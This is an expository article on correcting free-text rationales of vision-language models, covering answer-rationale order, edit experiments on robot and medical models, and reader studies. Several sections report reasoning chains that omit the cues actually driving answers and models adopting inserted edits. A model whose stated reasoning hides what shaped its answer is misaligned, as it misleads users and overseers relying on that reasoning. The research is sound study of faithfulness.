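# How users can correct the explanations of vision-language models

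## What a free-text rationale is, and what can be corrected in it

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use such models to caption photographs, read charts and inspect medical scans. Much of the research on them uses visual question answering, the task of answering questions about an image. Along with an answer, a model can produce a free-text rationale ("rationale" for short), which gives the reasons for the answer in ordinary sentences. A person who can see the image can check the rationale against it and try to correct any mistakes. How much a correction changes depends on how the rationale was produced.

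### From pixels to sentences

The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes three parts of a vision-language model: a visual encoder that turns the image into numbers, a language model that handles the text, and connecting layers that make the encoder's output available to the language model.

A common type of encoder cuts the image into small square patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, for example, a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes 196 patches. The encoder converts each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), then updates every vector using all the others, so the vector for a patch of grey asphalt also carries some information about the street around it. Vo calls the updated vectors visual tokens. Smaller patches keep finer detail but lengthen the sequence and require more computation.

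The language model receives the visual tokens and the question, which the system has split into text tokens (words or pieces of words). It generates its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the text so far, then picks one and appends it to the text. The probability of a text t₁, …, tₙ given the visual tokens v is the product of the terms p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v).

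The same loop produces the rationale. No separate part of the model inspects the computation and reports on it, so the clause that begins with "because" is generated text, just as the answer is. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the rule that each new token can draw only on tokens at earlier positions. A reason that follows the answer therefore cannot have helped to produce it.

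### Before the answer or after it

In a doctoral thesis on text models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes the possible orders of the answer and the rationale as formulas, which also apply when the input includes an image. In these formulas, x is the input (here the image and the question), y is the answer and z is the rationale.

- For a post-hoc rationale, which the model generates once the answer stands, it first draws y from p(y | x) and then z from p(z | x, y).
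- For a reasoning chain, which the model generates before the answer and then reads as part of its own input, it first draws z from p(z | x) and then y from p(y | x, z).

Some models learn the answer and the rationale jointly, as p(y, z | x), but a model that generates from left to right still has to produce one before the other.

The answer is not conditioned on a post-hoc rationale z, so editing the rationale does not change the answer unless the model runs again with the edited text in its input. In a reasoning chain, the answer is conditioned on z, and replacing z can shift the probabilities of the answers. However, z may also make no difference, as in a case from *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), where the chain put some yellow apples at the top of the picture and the answer correctly put them at the bottom right.

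A post-hoc rationale can even defend an answer that the model never gave. *ILLUME* (Brack, Schramowski and colleagues, 2023) treats rationale generation as a function f(i, q, a) = e, which takes an image, a question and an answer and returns an explanation. In the experiments, the researchers supplied the correct answer from the dataset, not the model's own. The paper states explicitly that "explanation" refers to the generated text and makes no claim about the model's inner workings.

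### Convincing and true to the model

*Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), a computer vision paper, contrasts two ways of explaining why a system labelled a bird a Western Grebe. The first cites a high activation in a particular filter of the network, which describes how the system reached its output. The second cites the bird's red eyes, which are evidence in the picture that fits the label. Anyone can check the second explanation by looking at the picture, but checking the first requires access to the network. Free-text rationales are nearly always of the second kind. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, would call this kind a justification, because it gives grounds for thinking a decision good without necessarily describing how the decision was made.

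Researchers now commonly call a rationale "plausible" if a reader finds it convincing and "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer. A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers do harm when they confuse the two. In its worst case, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing reason for it, and mistakes that reason for the program's actual basis.

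Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging its quality, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works. They still think researchers should measure faithfulness, but by degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Sun notes that this is hard because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness relies on a proxy.

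A user who can see the photograph can judge whether a rationale describes the photograph accurately and whether the rationale supports the answer, but cannot tell from reading it whether it reflects what produced the answer. The first two checks are still useful. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) write in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that generated rationales help people fact-check a system's output, though they warn that a rationale may differ from the decision it accompanies.

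### Rationales that people wrote

Models learn what a rationale looks like partly from examples by people, and two collections matter most here.

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built VQA-X, a dataset of 41,817 explanations for 32,886 question-answer pairs about 28,180 images. The explanations average between eight and nine words. The team favoured questions that a person was estimated to need to be at least nine years old to answer, because simpler ones, such as the colour of a banana, leave little to explain. They also included pairs of similar images for which the same question has different answers. These pairs help show whether a rationale describes evidence in the image or repeats a stock phrase for that type of question.

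One of the questions is "Can these people arrest someone?" The answer is "yes", and the human explanation is "Because they are Vancouver police". To write that explanation, a person has to see the police banner on the motorcycles and know from general knowledge that police can arrest people. A model can fail at either.

*A-OKVQA*, by Schwenk, Khandelwal and colleagues, puts more emphasis on knowledge. Its 24,903 questions require common sense or facts from outside the picture, and each has three rationales. Workers explained in one or two simple sentences why a given answer was correct, including any necessary facts that the image does not show.

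In both collections, the writers knew the answer before they wrote the explanation. *Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2017) reports the instructions for an earlier version of VQA-X, in which annotators received the image, the question and the answer, and wrote what would come after "because". The data therefore record why a person thinks an answer is right, not how a model arrived at it, and a model that learns to imitate them learns to be plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly point out that training any text generator on human explanations does not guarantee faithfulness. The collections also contain no corrections, since nobody in them is responding to a model's mistake. Researchers do use such data as a simulated user, comparing a model's rationale with the human one in place of feedback from a person.

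### One photograph, several mistakes

In an invented example, a photograph shows a street after a shower. The asphalt is drying in patches, and several people are carrying closed umbrellas. A user asks whether it is raining, and the model outputs: "Yes, because the umbrellas are open."

This is an error of perception. The stated reason, that the umbrellas are open, is false, but rain would be a sensible conclusion if it were true. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) defines such errors formally. Let e(I) be the evidence that a model extracts from an image I. Perception has failed when e(I) lacks the fact that the answer depends on, which here is that the umbrellas are closed.

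The output could instead be "Yes, because the people are carrying closed umbrellas and the street is wet." Both observations are correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because people close their umbrellas when the rain stops. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), which sorted failed reasoning chains by hand, describes this kind of error, an error of inference, as one where the model perceives the visual content correctly and then fails to reason about it.

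A third output might be "No, because nobody has an umbrella." The answer is right and the reason is wrong. A wrong step in a rationale whose final answer is right is a process error, and any score that counts only answers will pass over it. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) documents real cases, with correct answers at the end of chains that mention things the image does not contain. (That paper calls a chain "visually faithful" when it matches the image, which is a different property from being faithful to the model.)

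*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides errors more finely, adding errors of knowledge and errors in understanding the question. A model that took "Is it raining?" to mean "Has it rained?" would answer "yes" on this street even if it saw the scene correctly and reasoned soundly. In practice, the categories are harder to separate. Shi and colleagues had a language model plant exactly one error in each reasoning chain, then asked experts to discard any chain that was incoherent, mislabelled or could plausibly fit more than one category. Of 10,000 chains, 3,148 remained after three rounds of inspection. A rationale that was not constructed for a test may contain several mistakes, each leading to the next.

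The user also can't tell from the rationale alone whether an error in it caused the wrong answer. Suppose the model's computation did register the umbrellas as open, and this tipped the answer to "yes". The rationale is then false but faithful, and a user who points out that the umbrellas are closed has found the cause of the mistake. But if the model had learned in training to associate umbrellas in street scenes with rain, whether open or closed, the remark about open umbrellas is a plausible addition, and the user who corrects it has corrected something the answer didn't depend on.

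### What a correction may change

"Correcting the explanation" can mean changing the text of one rationale, the answer given with it, or what the model does with later images, and each of these can change without the others.

If the user replaces "open" with "closed" in a post-hoc rationale and changes nothing else, only the text changes. The sentence now reads "Yes, because the umbrellas are closed." It describes the photograph correctly, but the answer is still wrong, and the stated reason supports it less well than before.

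If the user objects that it is not raining and the model returns "No" with the same remark about open umbrellas, only the answer has changed. The remark matched the earlier wrong answer but does not support the correct one, so the response now contains a process error. The model may have changed its answer only because the user objected, since nothing in the exchange indicates that it took the umbrellas into account.

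Correcting both the rationale and the answer may not change how the model handles later images. When the user opens a new conversation with a similar photograph, the model repeats its mistake about open umbrellas, because the earlier exchange is no longer part of the input and nobody has altered the model or stored the correction. Conversely, a developer might train the model on the user's complaint so that it handles the next photograph of a drying street correctly, while the original wrong answer and its rationale remain in the user's records.

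Changing later behaviour is also the most demanding of these aims, because it raises the question of how far the change should extend. *ReasonEdit* (Qiu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers model editing, which changes a model's behaviour on chosen cases, and on cases like them, without retraining the whole model. It requires the edited model to give the intended answer in the corrected case, apply the correction to sufficiently similar cases, and leave its behaviour on unrelated cases unchanged. In the umbrella example, a good correction would help with closed umbrellas in another city and still let the model recognise a downpour in which every umbrella is open. A crude lesson such as "umbrellas do not mean rain" would fail in the downpour.

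Users and developers have four routes to such changes:

- **Critique:** the user comments on which step of the rationale is wrong and why, and the model answers again with the comment in its input.
- **Rewrite:** the user replaces part of the rationale by other text, and the model continues from there.
- **Stored correction:** the system keeps the correction, which for Qiu and colleagues consists of the right answer and the user's factual statements, and retrieves it when a related image and question arrive.
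- **Training:** developers adjust the model's internal parameters using people's judgements of its rationales, as Brack and colleagues propose to do with rationales that a person has marked as fitting.

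## Whether the answer depends on the rationale

The argument for correcting a rationale, instead of simply overruling the answer, is that the model produced its answer from the wrong reason given in the rationale, so changing the reason will change the answer. A user can check whether the reason is wrong by looking at the photograph, but can't tell from reading the rationale whether the model used that reason to produce its answer.

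### What the order of writing allows

Editing a post-hoc rationale cannot change the answer, because the model has already given it. When the model instead writes a reasoning chain z before answering, the user can replace z with an edited version z′. The model then samples its answer y from p(y | x, z′), where x is the image and the question, so the edit can change the answer.

The new probabilities may still equal the old ones. The image remains in the condition next to the text, and a network that took everything it needed from the image would give the same answer whatever the chain contained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "yes, it is raining" a probability of 0.9 when its chain mentions open umbrellas. After the rewrite to "closed", a model that relies on the text might drop to 0.2, while a model that relies on the image would stay near 0.9. Both are consistent with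 the formula. (A caption bottleneck model, which answers from a written description without the image, has no such second route.)

The second premise, which concerns where the old answer came from, is also stronger than a user needs. A user who edits the rationale needs only the new text to change the answer, whatever produced the old one. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) points out that some hidden variable may drive both the chain of thought and the answer. In that case the original reason did not produce the answer, but different text in its place might still override it. Experiments that alter a chain and observe the answer are therefore better evidence of what an edit can do than of whether the original rationale was faithful.

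### Putting the answer first

One way to test whether the answer depends on the rationale is to change the order in which the model generates them, without editing the text. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, 2026) asked two models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, for an answer and a short rationale in a single response. The instructions differed only in whether the answer or the rationale came first.

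On the easy questions of A-OKVQA, the order of the rationale and the answer hardly mattered. Qwen got 86.2 percent right with the rationale first and 87.8 percent with the answer first, and it gave the same answer in both orders 91.5 percent of the time. On the hard questions, writing the rationale first raised Qwen's accuracy from 75.7 to 80.0 percent and lowered LLaVA's from 75.7 to 65.7 percent. There were only 70 hard questions, however, so LLaVA's ten-point drop amounts to seven answers.

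The largest differences came from tasks that require comparing text and image closely. In e-SNLI-VE, a model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. For contradictions, Qwen's F1 score (which combines the share of contradictions it caught with the share of its reported contradictions that were correct) was 79.2 with the rationale first and 52.1 with the answer first. LLaVA scored higher with the answer first, at 75.6 compared with 62.4. Winoground pairs two images with two captions that use the same words in a different order. When Qwen had to pick the image for the first caption, its accuracy was 71.5 percent with the rationale first and 42.5 percent with the answer first. For the second caption, accuracy was 55.5 percent with the rationale first and 82.5 percent with the answer first.

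Liang and colleagues treat agreement between the two orders as a sign that the rationale is faithful. That inference is weak, because a model whose answers did not depend on its rationales would also give the same answer in both orders. LLaVA came close to this on Winoground. It nearly always chose the first image, so it was right about 95 percent of the time when the first image was correct and 0.8 percent of the time when it was not. In the latter case, its answers agreed across the two orders 98.7 percent of the time. Disagreement is better evidence, because it means that writing the rationale first changed the answer, though some of the change may be due to formatting. With the rationale first, the models more often broke the required format or rejected all the options, which made their answers harder to score.

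In one example, LLaVA's answer depended on whether it wrote its rationale before or after answering. The question asked what the orange vehicles in a photograph of an airport were for, and LLaVA chose the correct option, "air traffic", when it answered first. When it wrote the rationale first, it described the vehicles as probably shuttles or trucks for passengers and luggage, and then chose "shuttle". A user who rewrote that description would be changing text that the model reads before it answers. After training on human rationales, LLaVA answered "air traffic" first and then explained that the vehicles were passenger shuttles. Correcting that explanation could not have affected the answer, because LLaVA had already given it.

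### A wrong instruction and a right chain

Changing the order shows that writing a rationale first can matter, but not that any particular statement in it does. Testing that requires changing the statement. The clearest such test uses a robot. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, 2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that produces motor commands from a camera image and a typed instruction. Before acting, it writes a reasoning chain that names the objects in the scene and the next movement, a method called embodied chain-of-thought. It then produces ten actions from the image, the instruction and the chain before writing a new chain.

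The ten simulated tasks, such as turning on a stove or putting a bowl on a plate, all take place in the same scene. Every goal is possible there, so the image does not show which one the robot should pursue. To make the texts inconsistent, the researchers used a program that swaps object names, turning "turn on the stove" into "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes in each of four conditions.

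| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | The same, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written by the model from the correct instruction, then inserted | 59.3% |

The last two conditions used the same wrong instructions and starting positions and differed only in the chain. The correct chain raised success by 47.8 points, with an improvement on all ten tasks. It was the only part of the input that still named the original goal, so its text must have guided the arm. Pairing a correct instruction with a wrong chain lowered success by 20.8 points.

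Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues wrote down a prediction that the correct chain would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the clean reference. The average gap was 38 points, and they report that the prediction failed. The effect also varied widely by task. The correct chain raised success from 3.3 to 90 percent on "turn on the stove", but only from 0 to 10 percent on "put the wine bottle on the rack".

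The experiment does not show what caused the remaining gap. The wrong instruction may still have influenced the actions, or two contradictory texts may disrupt the model regardless of their content. Inserting a chain also duplicated the markers around it, and nobody measured how that affected success. The experiment also does not separate the benefit of supplying a correct chain from the benefit of removing a wrong one, which would require another condition with an empty chain.

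A user editing a chain would face different conditions. The inserted text matched the model's own style, fitted the current image, and was renewed every ten steps, which is more than a user could provide by typing a single sentence. But a user would rarely leave a wrong instruction in place while correcting the reasoning.

Some robot models can act without writing out their reasoning, which leaves users no text to correct. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes ERVLA, a model that learns from written reasoning during training but can act without writing any. Its developers chose this design because errors accumulated when the model had to write out its reasoning before each action. The reasoning used in training may still have shaped how ERVLA behaves.

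### Changing one detail about an image

In the robot tasks, the goal was available only in words, but in visual question answering the evidence is usually in the picture, so a model may rely on the picture instead of the text. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a user's edit in this setting. Two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, answered questions about X-rays and other scans and justified their answers. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, then changed one clinical detail in each justification, for example from left to right or from present to absent, and recorded which answer the edited text implied. The medical model answered again with the edited text in its input.

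The main score is the percentage of cases in which the model changed its answer to the one the edit implied. When the edited text appeared in place of the model's own reasoning, immediately before the answer, this happened in 73.5 percent of cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6 percent for MedGemma. When the prompt presented the same text as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3 and 55.9 percent. Paraphrases that changed no clinical fact changed at most 3.3 percent of answers, so the effect came from the content of the edits, not the rewording.

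Describing the edited text as the model's own had less effect than putting it in the place of the model's own output. When the prompt labelled the text "your own earlier finding", LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer in only 16 percent of cases. Letting users edit a chain directly could therefore produce quite different results from pasting the edited chain into a new message, even if the two look alike on the screen.

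No radiologist checked GPT-4o-mini's judgement of which answer each edit implied. The edits were also made without regard to the correct answer, and a model that readily follows good corrections will also follow mistaken ones. When the prompt presented the edits as evidence, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 71.8 to 47.6 percent, as 172 right answers became wrong and 46 wrong answers became right.

For ordinary photographs, the measured effects are smaller. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that zoom in on parts of a picture as they reason and so produce chains of both sentences and image crops. Adding small mistakes to the sentences lowered average accuracy by 9 to 13 points for DeepEyes and by 3 to 8 for Pixel-Reasoner, depending on the benchmark. Replacing the crops with the wrong part of the picture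 lowered it by less than 2 points. A user of these models who corrected a misplaced crop would therefore gain little unless the sentences changed too.

Most answers stayed the same when the text contained mistakes. The answers may still have depended on the text, because an inserted mistake may concern a detail that is irrelevant to the answer. Bhowal and colleagues counted only edits that implied a different answer, which probably explains part of the difference between their figures and these.

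How much the answer depends on the rationale also varies by model. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports that incorrect chains of thought or misleading captions substantially reduced the performance of open-source reasoning models, while closed commercial models held up much better. This resistance protects answers from mistaken users, but tests with wrong text cannot show whether the same models would accept a correct rewrite.

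### Whether the edit gives away the answer

An edit may also succeed for a reason that has little to do with reasoning. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, gave Qwen2.5-VL 50 photographs with recoloured objects, along with misleading marks in the image and a misleading hint in the text. They then supplied different openings for the model's response and checked which answer it preferred:

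- With the chain the model had written under the misleading cues, it got 3 of 50 right.
- With the chain it had written for the same scene without those cues, it got 30 right.
- With only the answer from that clean run and no reasoning, it got 38 right.
- With the clean chain after the researchers had removed the words that identified the answer, it got 1 right.

When given only an answer, the model adopted it in all 50 cases, including the 12 in which the answer was wrong. The rise from 3 to 30 therefore doesn't show that good reasoning repaired the answers, since naming the answer alone produced a larger improvement.

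With the answer removed, the clean chains contained mostly general remarks about how to approach the question, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues caution that specific visual reasoning might still have helped. This limits how far the result applies to users' edits, because the experiment did not test edits such as "The umbrellas are closed", a specific observation that does not contain the word "no". The medical edits come closer to such a test, but for a question such as whether a mass is present, changing "present" to "absent" nearly states the answer.

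The same doubt applies to human rationales. Liang and colleagues found that both of their models answered A-OKVQA questions almost perfectly when given human-written rationales. The writers already knew the right answers, so the rationales may contain or hint at them.

In tests on other models, replacing a misled rationale with a clean one improved accuracy in nine of twelve comparisons for open models and six of seven for commercial ones. On questions about coloured polygons, Qwen3.5 went from 22 to 36 correct answers out of 50, Gemma 3 stayed at 1 out of 50, and a version of GPT-6 fell from 17 to 11 out of 46. For the commercial models, the researchers had to put the clean rationale in a user message because they could not place it in the model's own response.

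### Causes that the rationale leaves out

Even a model that follows every edit may give its user nothing useful to edit, because the text may omit the cause of its error. To test for such omissions, Balasubramanian and colleagues added irrelevant cues to 100 questions about which of two objects in a picture was closer to the camera. Some cues were textual, such as a hint or asterisks around one option, and others were visual, such as a thicker box around one of the objects. If a model was more accurate when the cue pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to the wrong one, the cue was influencing it. The researchers then used GPT-4.1 to check whether the model's reasoning chains mentioned the cue.

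Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length mentioned the textual hints fairly often and the visual cues less often. They almost never mentioned box thickness or left-right position. The other models effectively never mentioned any kind of cue. If a thick border changed the answer but the chain of thought describes only the furniture, a user can check every sentence without finding any mention of the border.

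Some chains reached a wrong answer without a false observation. One described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. *Journey Before Destination* also documents a chain that describes the image accurately but ends in a wrong answer. A user can point out the contradiction, but there is no wrong observation to replace. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest treating such sudden reversals as a warning that something outside the stated reasoning influenced the answer, although the reversals were less common when the cue was visual.

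The same thing happens with associations that models learn in training. When asked whether a bird was a waterbird or a landbird, the models often acknowledged relying on the background. None acknowledged relying on gender when asked whether a celebrity had blond hair, although many mentioned it and their accuracy depended on it. The researchers suspect that models acknowledge a cue when relying on it sounds reasonable. If so, the influences that are hardest to defend would also be the hardest for users to find.

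Training a model on rationales does not reliably tie its rationales more closely to the visual evidence. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), such training made the rationale and the decision agree 99.1 percent of the time on average. But when researchers altered the visual evidence that a rationale relied on, the trained models responded 65.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for untrained models prompted to reason. The trained models would look more coherent to a user, even though there was less sign that the evidence they stated mattered.

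### Which tasks give an edit a hold

The text has the most influence when it supplies something that the image does not. Trinh and colleagues had earlier swapped object names in the chain across four sets of robot tasks. Success fell by 19.3 points in the set where only language determined the goal. It fell by 6.2 points where language picked out one of two identical bowls, and by 4.7 and 3.2 points in the other two sets, where the scene or a fixed type of action determined most of the task. In the medical study, replacing the scan with a grey rectangle raised the rate at which MedGemma's answers changed after an edit from 55.9 to 68.3 percent, so the scan had been keeping some answers from changing. For LLaVA-Med, the increase was only 2.4 points.

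The effect also depends on what the edit changes. When the edited text was placed where the model's own reasoning would go, switching between "present" and "absent" changed the answer to match in 86 percent of cases for LLaVA-Med and 74.3 percent for MedGemma. Switching between left and right did so in 17.2 percent of 29 cases for LLaVA-Med and 47.4 percent of 38 cases for MedGemma. If a clinician corrects the side of a finding in the text, the answer may not change to match.

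The chain contributes more to the answer when problems are long. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) cut off the chains of 18 models after each step and asked for an answer. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as they were given more of their own chains, while the accuracy of models trained only to follow instructions changed little. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy was high after the first steps and stayed flat for most models. Many models already favoured their final answer before the chain began or within its first few steps, and the later steps tended to reinforce it.

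An edit may still work when the curve is flat, because accuracy would also stay unchanged if later steps merely agreed with earlier ones. But a flat curve suggests that a user who corrects an early step should delete the steps after it and have the model rewrite them. Otherwise the model will still read several sentences that support the old answer.

A user who wants a correction to affect the answer should therefore ask for the rationale first, change the specific observation that supports the answer, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model may be relying on its own reading of the image, or on something not in the rationale. Telling the model the right answer will often change its answer, but this works only for users who already know the right answer, and it doesn't show them why the model was wrong.

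## Whether users can find the error by reading

A user can correct only the mistakes they notice. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked what time of day it is in a photograph of a building with a clock. The model answers "noon" and explains that there is a clock on the building and the shadows suggest the sun is at its peak. The right answer is "afternoon".

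A reader needs to see the photograph to check the shadows and the clock. Without it, the reader has only a reasonable-sounding text to go on. The rationale also never gives the time on the clock. The building does have a clock, but that fits any time of day. If the model had written that the clock showed twelve, anyone looking at the photograph could have caught the mistake.

Readers can spot some errors from the text alone. In another of their examples, the model calls a surface "empty" when the right answer is "crowded", and describes a black cat in front of a computer screen as the only object there. The screen is also an object, so a careful reader could doubt the answer without seeing the picture.

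Readers need knowledge of the subject to find other errors. Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *What if you said that differently?*, asked health workers to comment on a text-only model's answers about medical research. In one answer, the model concluded that vitamin D deficiency was related to a certain joint disorder because most of the patients had low levels. A participant objected that the research had no control group, so low levels might be just as common in people without the disorder. A reader who only compared the rationale with its source, sentence by sentence, could easily miss this problem.

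### Reading with the image in view

Readers miss many errors even when they can see the image. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one picture of a social situation with a short description, a reasoning chain, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had taken error-free chains and added a single type of error to some of them. Readers then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

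Readers reported an error in 69.0 percent of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3 percent of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4 percent of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5 percent of the chains without errors. Even with the picture on the screen, they therefore missed about a third of the invented details. Missing steps, which readers overlooked most often, were also the most common error in chains that six vision-language models wrote for similar scenes.

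Readers reported errors in 50.4 percent of chains with hedged wording ("might", "perhaps") and 40.5 percent of chains with confident wording ("clearly", "without doubt"). Readers who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict almost as much as those who read a chain without one.

Moral judgements made the test hard, because they often have no settled answer and some readers may have thought a missing step was too obvious to mention. But the test was also easier than ordinary use, because people were asked to look for an error and could answer "yes" without saying where it was. Users have to say where an error is to correct it.

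### When a rationale makes a wrong answer look better

A common objection to showing rationales is that fluent reasons make people more willing to accept wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested a related concern, that explanations make people overestimate what a visual question answering system can do. They gave colour and greyscale versions of images to small models trained to explain their answers, and kept only the questions that the models got right in colour and wrong in greyscale. The 160 participants always saw the colour image and did not know that the models had been given greyscale versions. Half saw only the answers, and the other half also saw the explanations. All participants rated the system's abilities on five-point scales.

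People who read the explanations gave higher ratings for recognising colours than people who did not, which should not have happened if the explanations revealed the defect. For the greyscale inputs, the average colour rating was between 1.69 and 1.84 without explanations, depending on the model and dataset, and between 1.93 and 2.36 with them. Ratings of overall competence were also higher, at 1.60–1.91 without explanations and 1.88–2.21 with them.

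One of the explanations suggests why. Asked what season a photograph showed, a model working from the greyscale version answered "fall", because "the trees are green and the grass is dry". It could guess "green" without colour information because trees usually are green. A participant would see green trees in the colour photograph and conclude that the model had seen their colour too. A user who made the same inference would look for the cause of the mistake in the wrong place.

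However, the ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the explanations did not persuade people that these systems were good. Sieker and colleagues measured opinions of the system but not whether people accepted particular answers.

A follow-up experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to measuring acceptance. Participants judged whether a model's answers were correct without seeing the image, first from the answer alone and again after reading the rationale. In one group of 300 judgements, the share marked "unsure" fell from 65.3 to 19.0 percent, while accuracy among the remaining judgements dropped from 67.3 to 63.4 percent. Correct judgements rose from about 70 to 154 and wrong ones from about 34 to 89. The rationales in this group made people more willing to decide but did not improve their accuracy. Uncertainty also fell sharply in the other groups, but the change in accuracy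 ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of almost 11.

### Scores that warn the reader

He and colleagues propose to offset this by scoring each rationale and showing the reader the score. The scores are meant for people who can't check the image themselves, such as blind users. They define two qualities.

**Visual fidelity** is the extent to which a rationale agrees with the image. A language model turns the details in the rationale into yes/no questions, such as "Is there a clock on the building?", phrased so that "yes" confirms the detail. A vision-language model then answers each question from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers, which was 0.50 for the "noon" rationale.

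**Contrastiveness** is the extent to which a rationale rules out the other possible answers. The program first masks every mention of an answer option in the rationale, so that the words "it was noon" can't settle the matter. It then turns the question and each option into a statement, such as "The photo was taken in the afternoon." A third model estimates the probability that the masked rationale P implies each statement. If h₀ is the statement for the model's own answer and the sum runs over all the options, the score is

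Pr(P implies h₀) / Σⱼ Pr(P implies hⱼ).

The "noon" rationale implied "noon" with a probability of 0.98, but it also implied "afternoon" with a probability of 0.72, which lowered its score to 0.57. This calculation does not use the image. It can show that the reasons fit several answers but not that they are false, so the researchers also multiplied the two scores together.

The main study used 100 questions from A-OKVQA, half of which the model had answered incorrectly. Thirty people per condition judged ten questions each, giving 300 judgements per condition. They saw the question, the options, the model's answer and its rationale, but not the image, and chose "correct", "incorrect" or "unsure". A timer stopped them from answering before they could have read the text, and each judgement could earn or lose them ten cents.

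| Shown with the rationale | Accuracy, leaving out "unsure" | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1% | 60.7% | 14.0% |
| A random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 18.0% |
| Visual fidelity, as a number | 62.9% | 58.7% | 10.0% |
| Contrastiveness, as a number | 64.1% | 56.7% | 8.7% |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 45.3% | 8.7% |
| Visual fidelity, in words | 68.6% | 45.3% | 11.3% |

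Showing people the product alongside the rationale lowered the share of wrong answers they accepted by 15.4 percentage points, compared with showing the rationale alone. Showing a random number lowered it by 10 points, apparently because any score makes people more suspicious, but people then also rejected more right answers, so their accuracy hardly changed. With the product, people accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected fewer right ones, though they still accepted almost half of the wrong answers.

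Readers responded to the number and paid little attention to what it was supposed to measure. When the researchers relabelled the product as visual fidelity or as contrastiveness, the results were nearly the same. A number is enough for someone deciding whether to trust an answer, but a user who wants to correct the rationale also needs to know which statement to doubt. The version in words provides this by listing up to two details that the checking model confirmed and up to two that it did not. It worked better than the same score as a number. Describing contrastiveness in words, by naming other answers that the rationale would also support, lowered accuracy from 64.1 to 61.3 percent.

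On questions from VizWiz, which blind and low-vision people asked about photos they had taken, the worded version of visual fidelity raised accuracy from 59.4 to 69.1 percent and cut the share of wrong answers that participants accepted from 55.3 to 42.0 percent. However, the study did not specifically recruit blind users. A blind user who learns that the model's remark about shadows is doubtful can challenge it but can't say what the shadows look like.

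The checks were fairly reliable. In a sample of 210 questions, experts judged that about 95 percent were about details that were in the rationale and could be checked in the image, and that about 95 percent of the checking model's answers were right. But the checker was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got 91.0 percent of a larger A-OKVQA sample right. LLaVA-1.5, the model whose answers people were judging, got 69.6 percent right, so part of the benefit may come from getting a second opinion from a stronger model. Two smaller checkers also gave higher scores on average to rationales for right answers, but nobody tested whether their scores helped readers.

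### Letting a program check each step

A check against the image can also run before the user reads anything. In *CoRGI* (Yi and Shang, 2026), a model writes a reasoning chain, and a small classifier picks out the steps that depend on the picture. For each of these steps, an object detector finds the relevant region and a vision-language model describes what is there. The original model then uses its chain and the descriptions to give a final answer. Accuracy rose on all five benchmarks and for all three models. LLaVA-1.6 gained 5 to 9 points on most benchmarks, and stronger models gained less.

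These gains are in the model's answers, not in readers' ability to find mistakes, although a user could compare the descriptions with the chain to see where they disagree. Like the visual fidelity score, the check covers only what the rationale mentions, so it can't detect omissions. Contrastiveness can flag an omission if the stated reasons fit several answers, as they did for the photograph with the clock, but it doesn't identify the missing detail.

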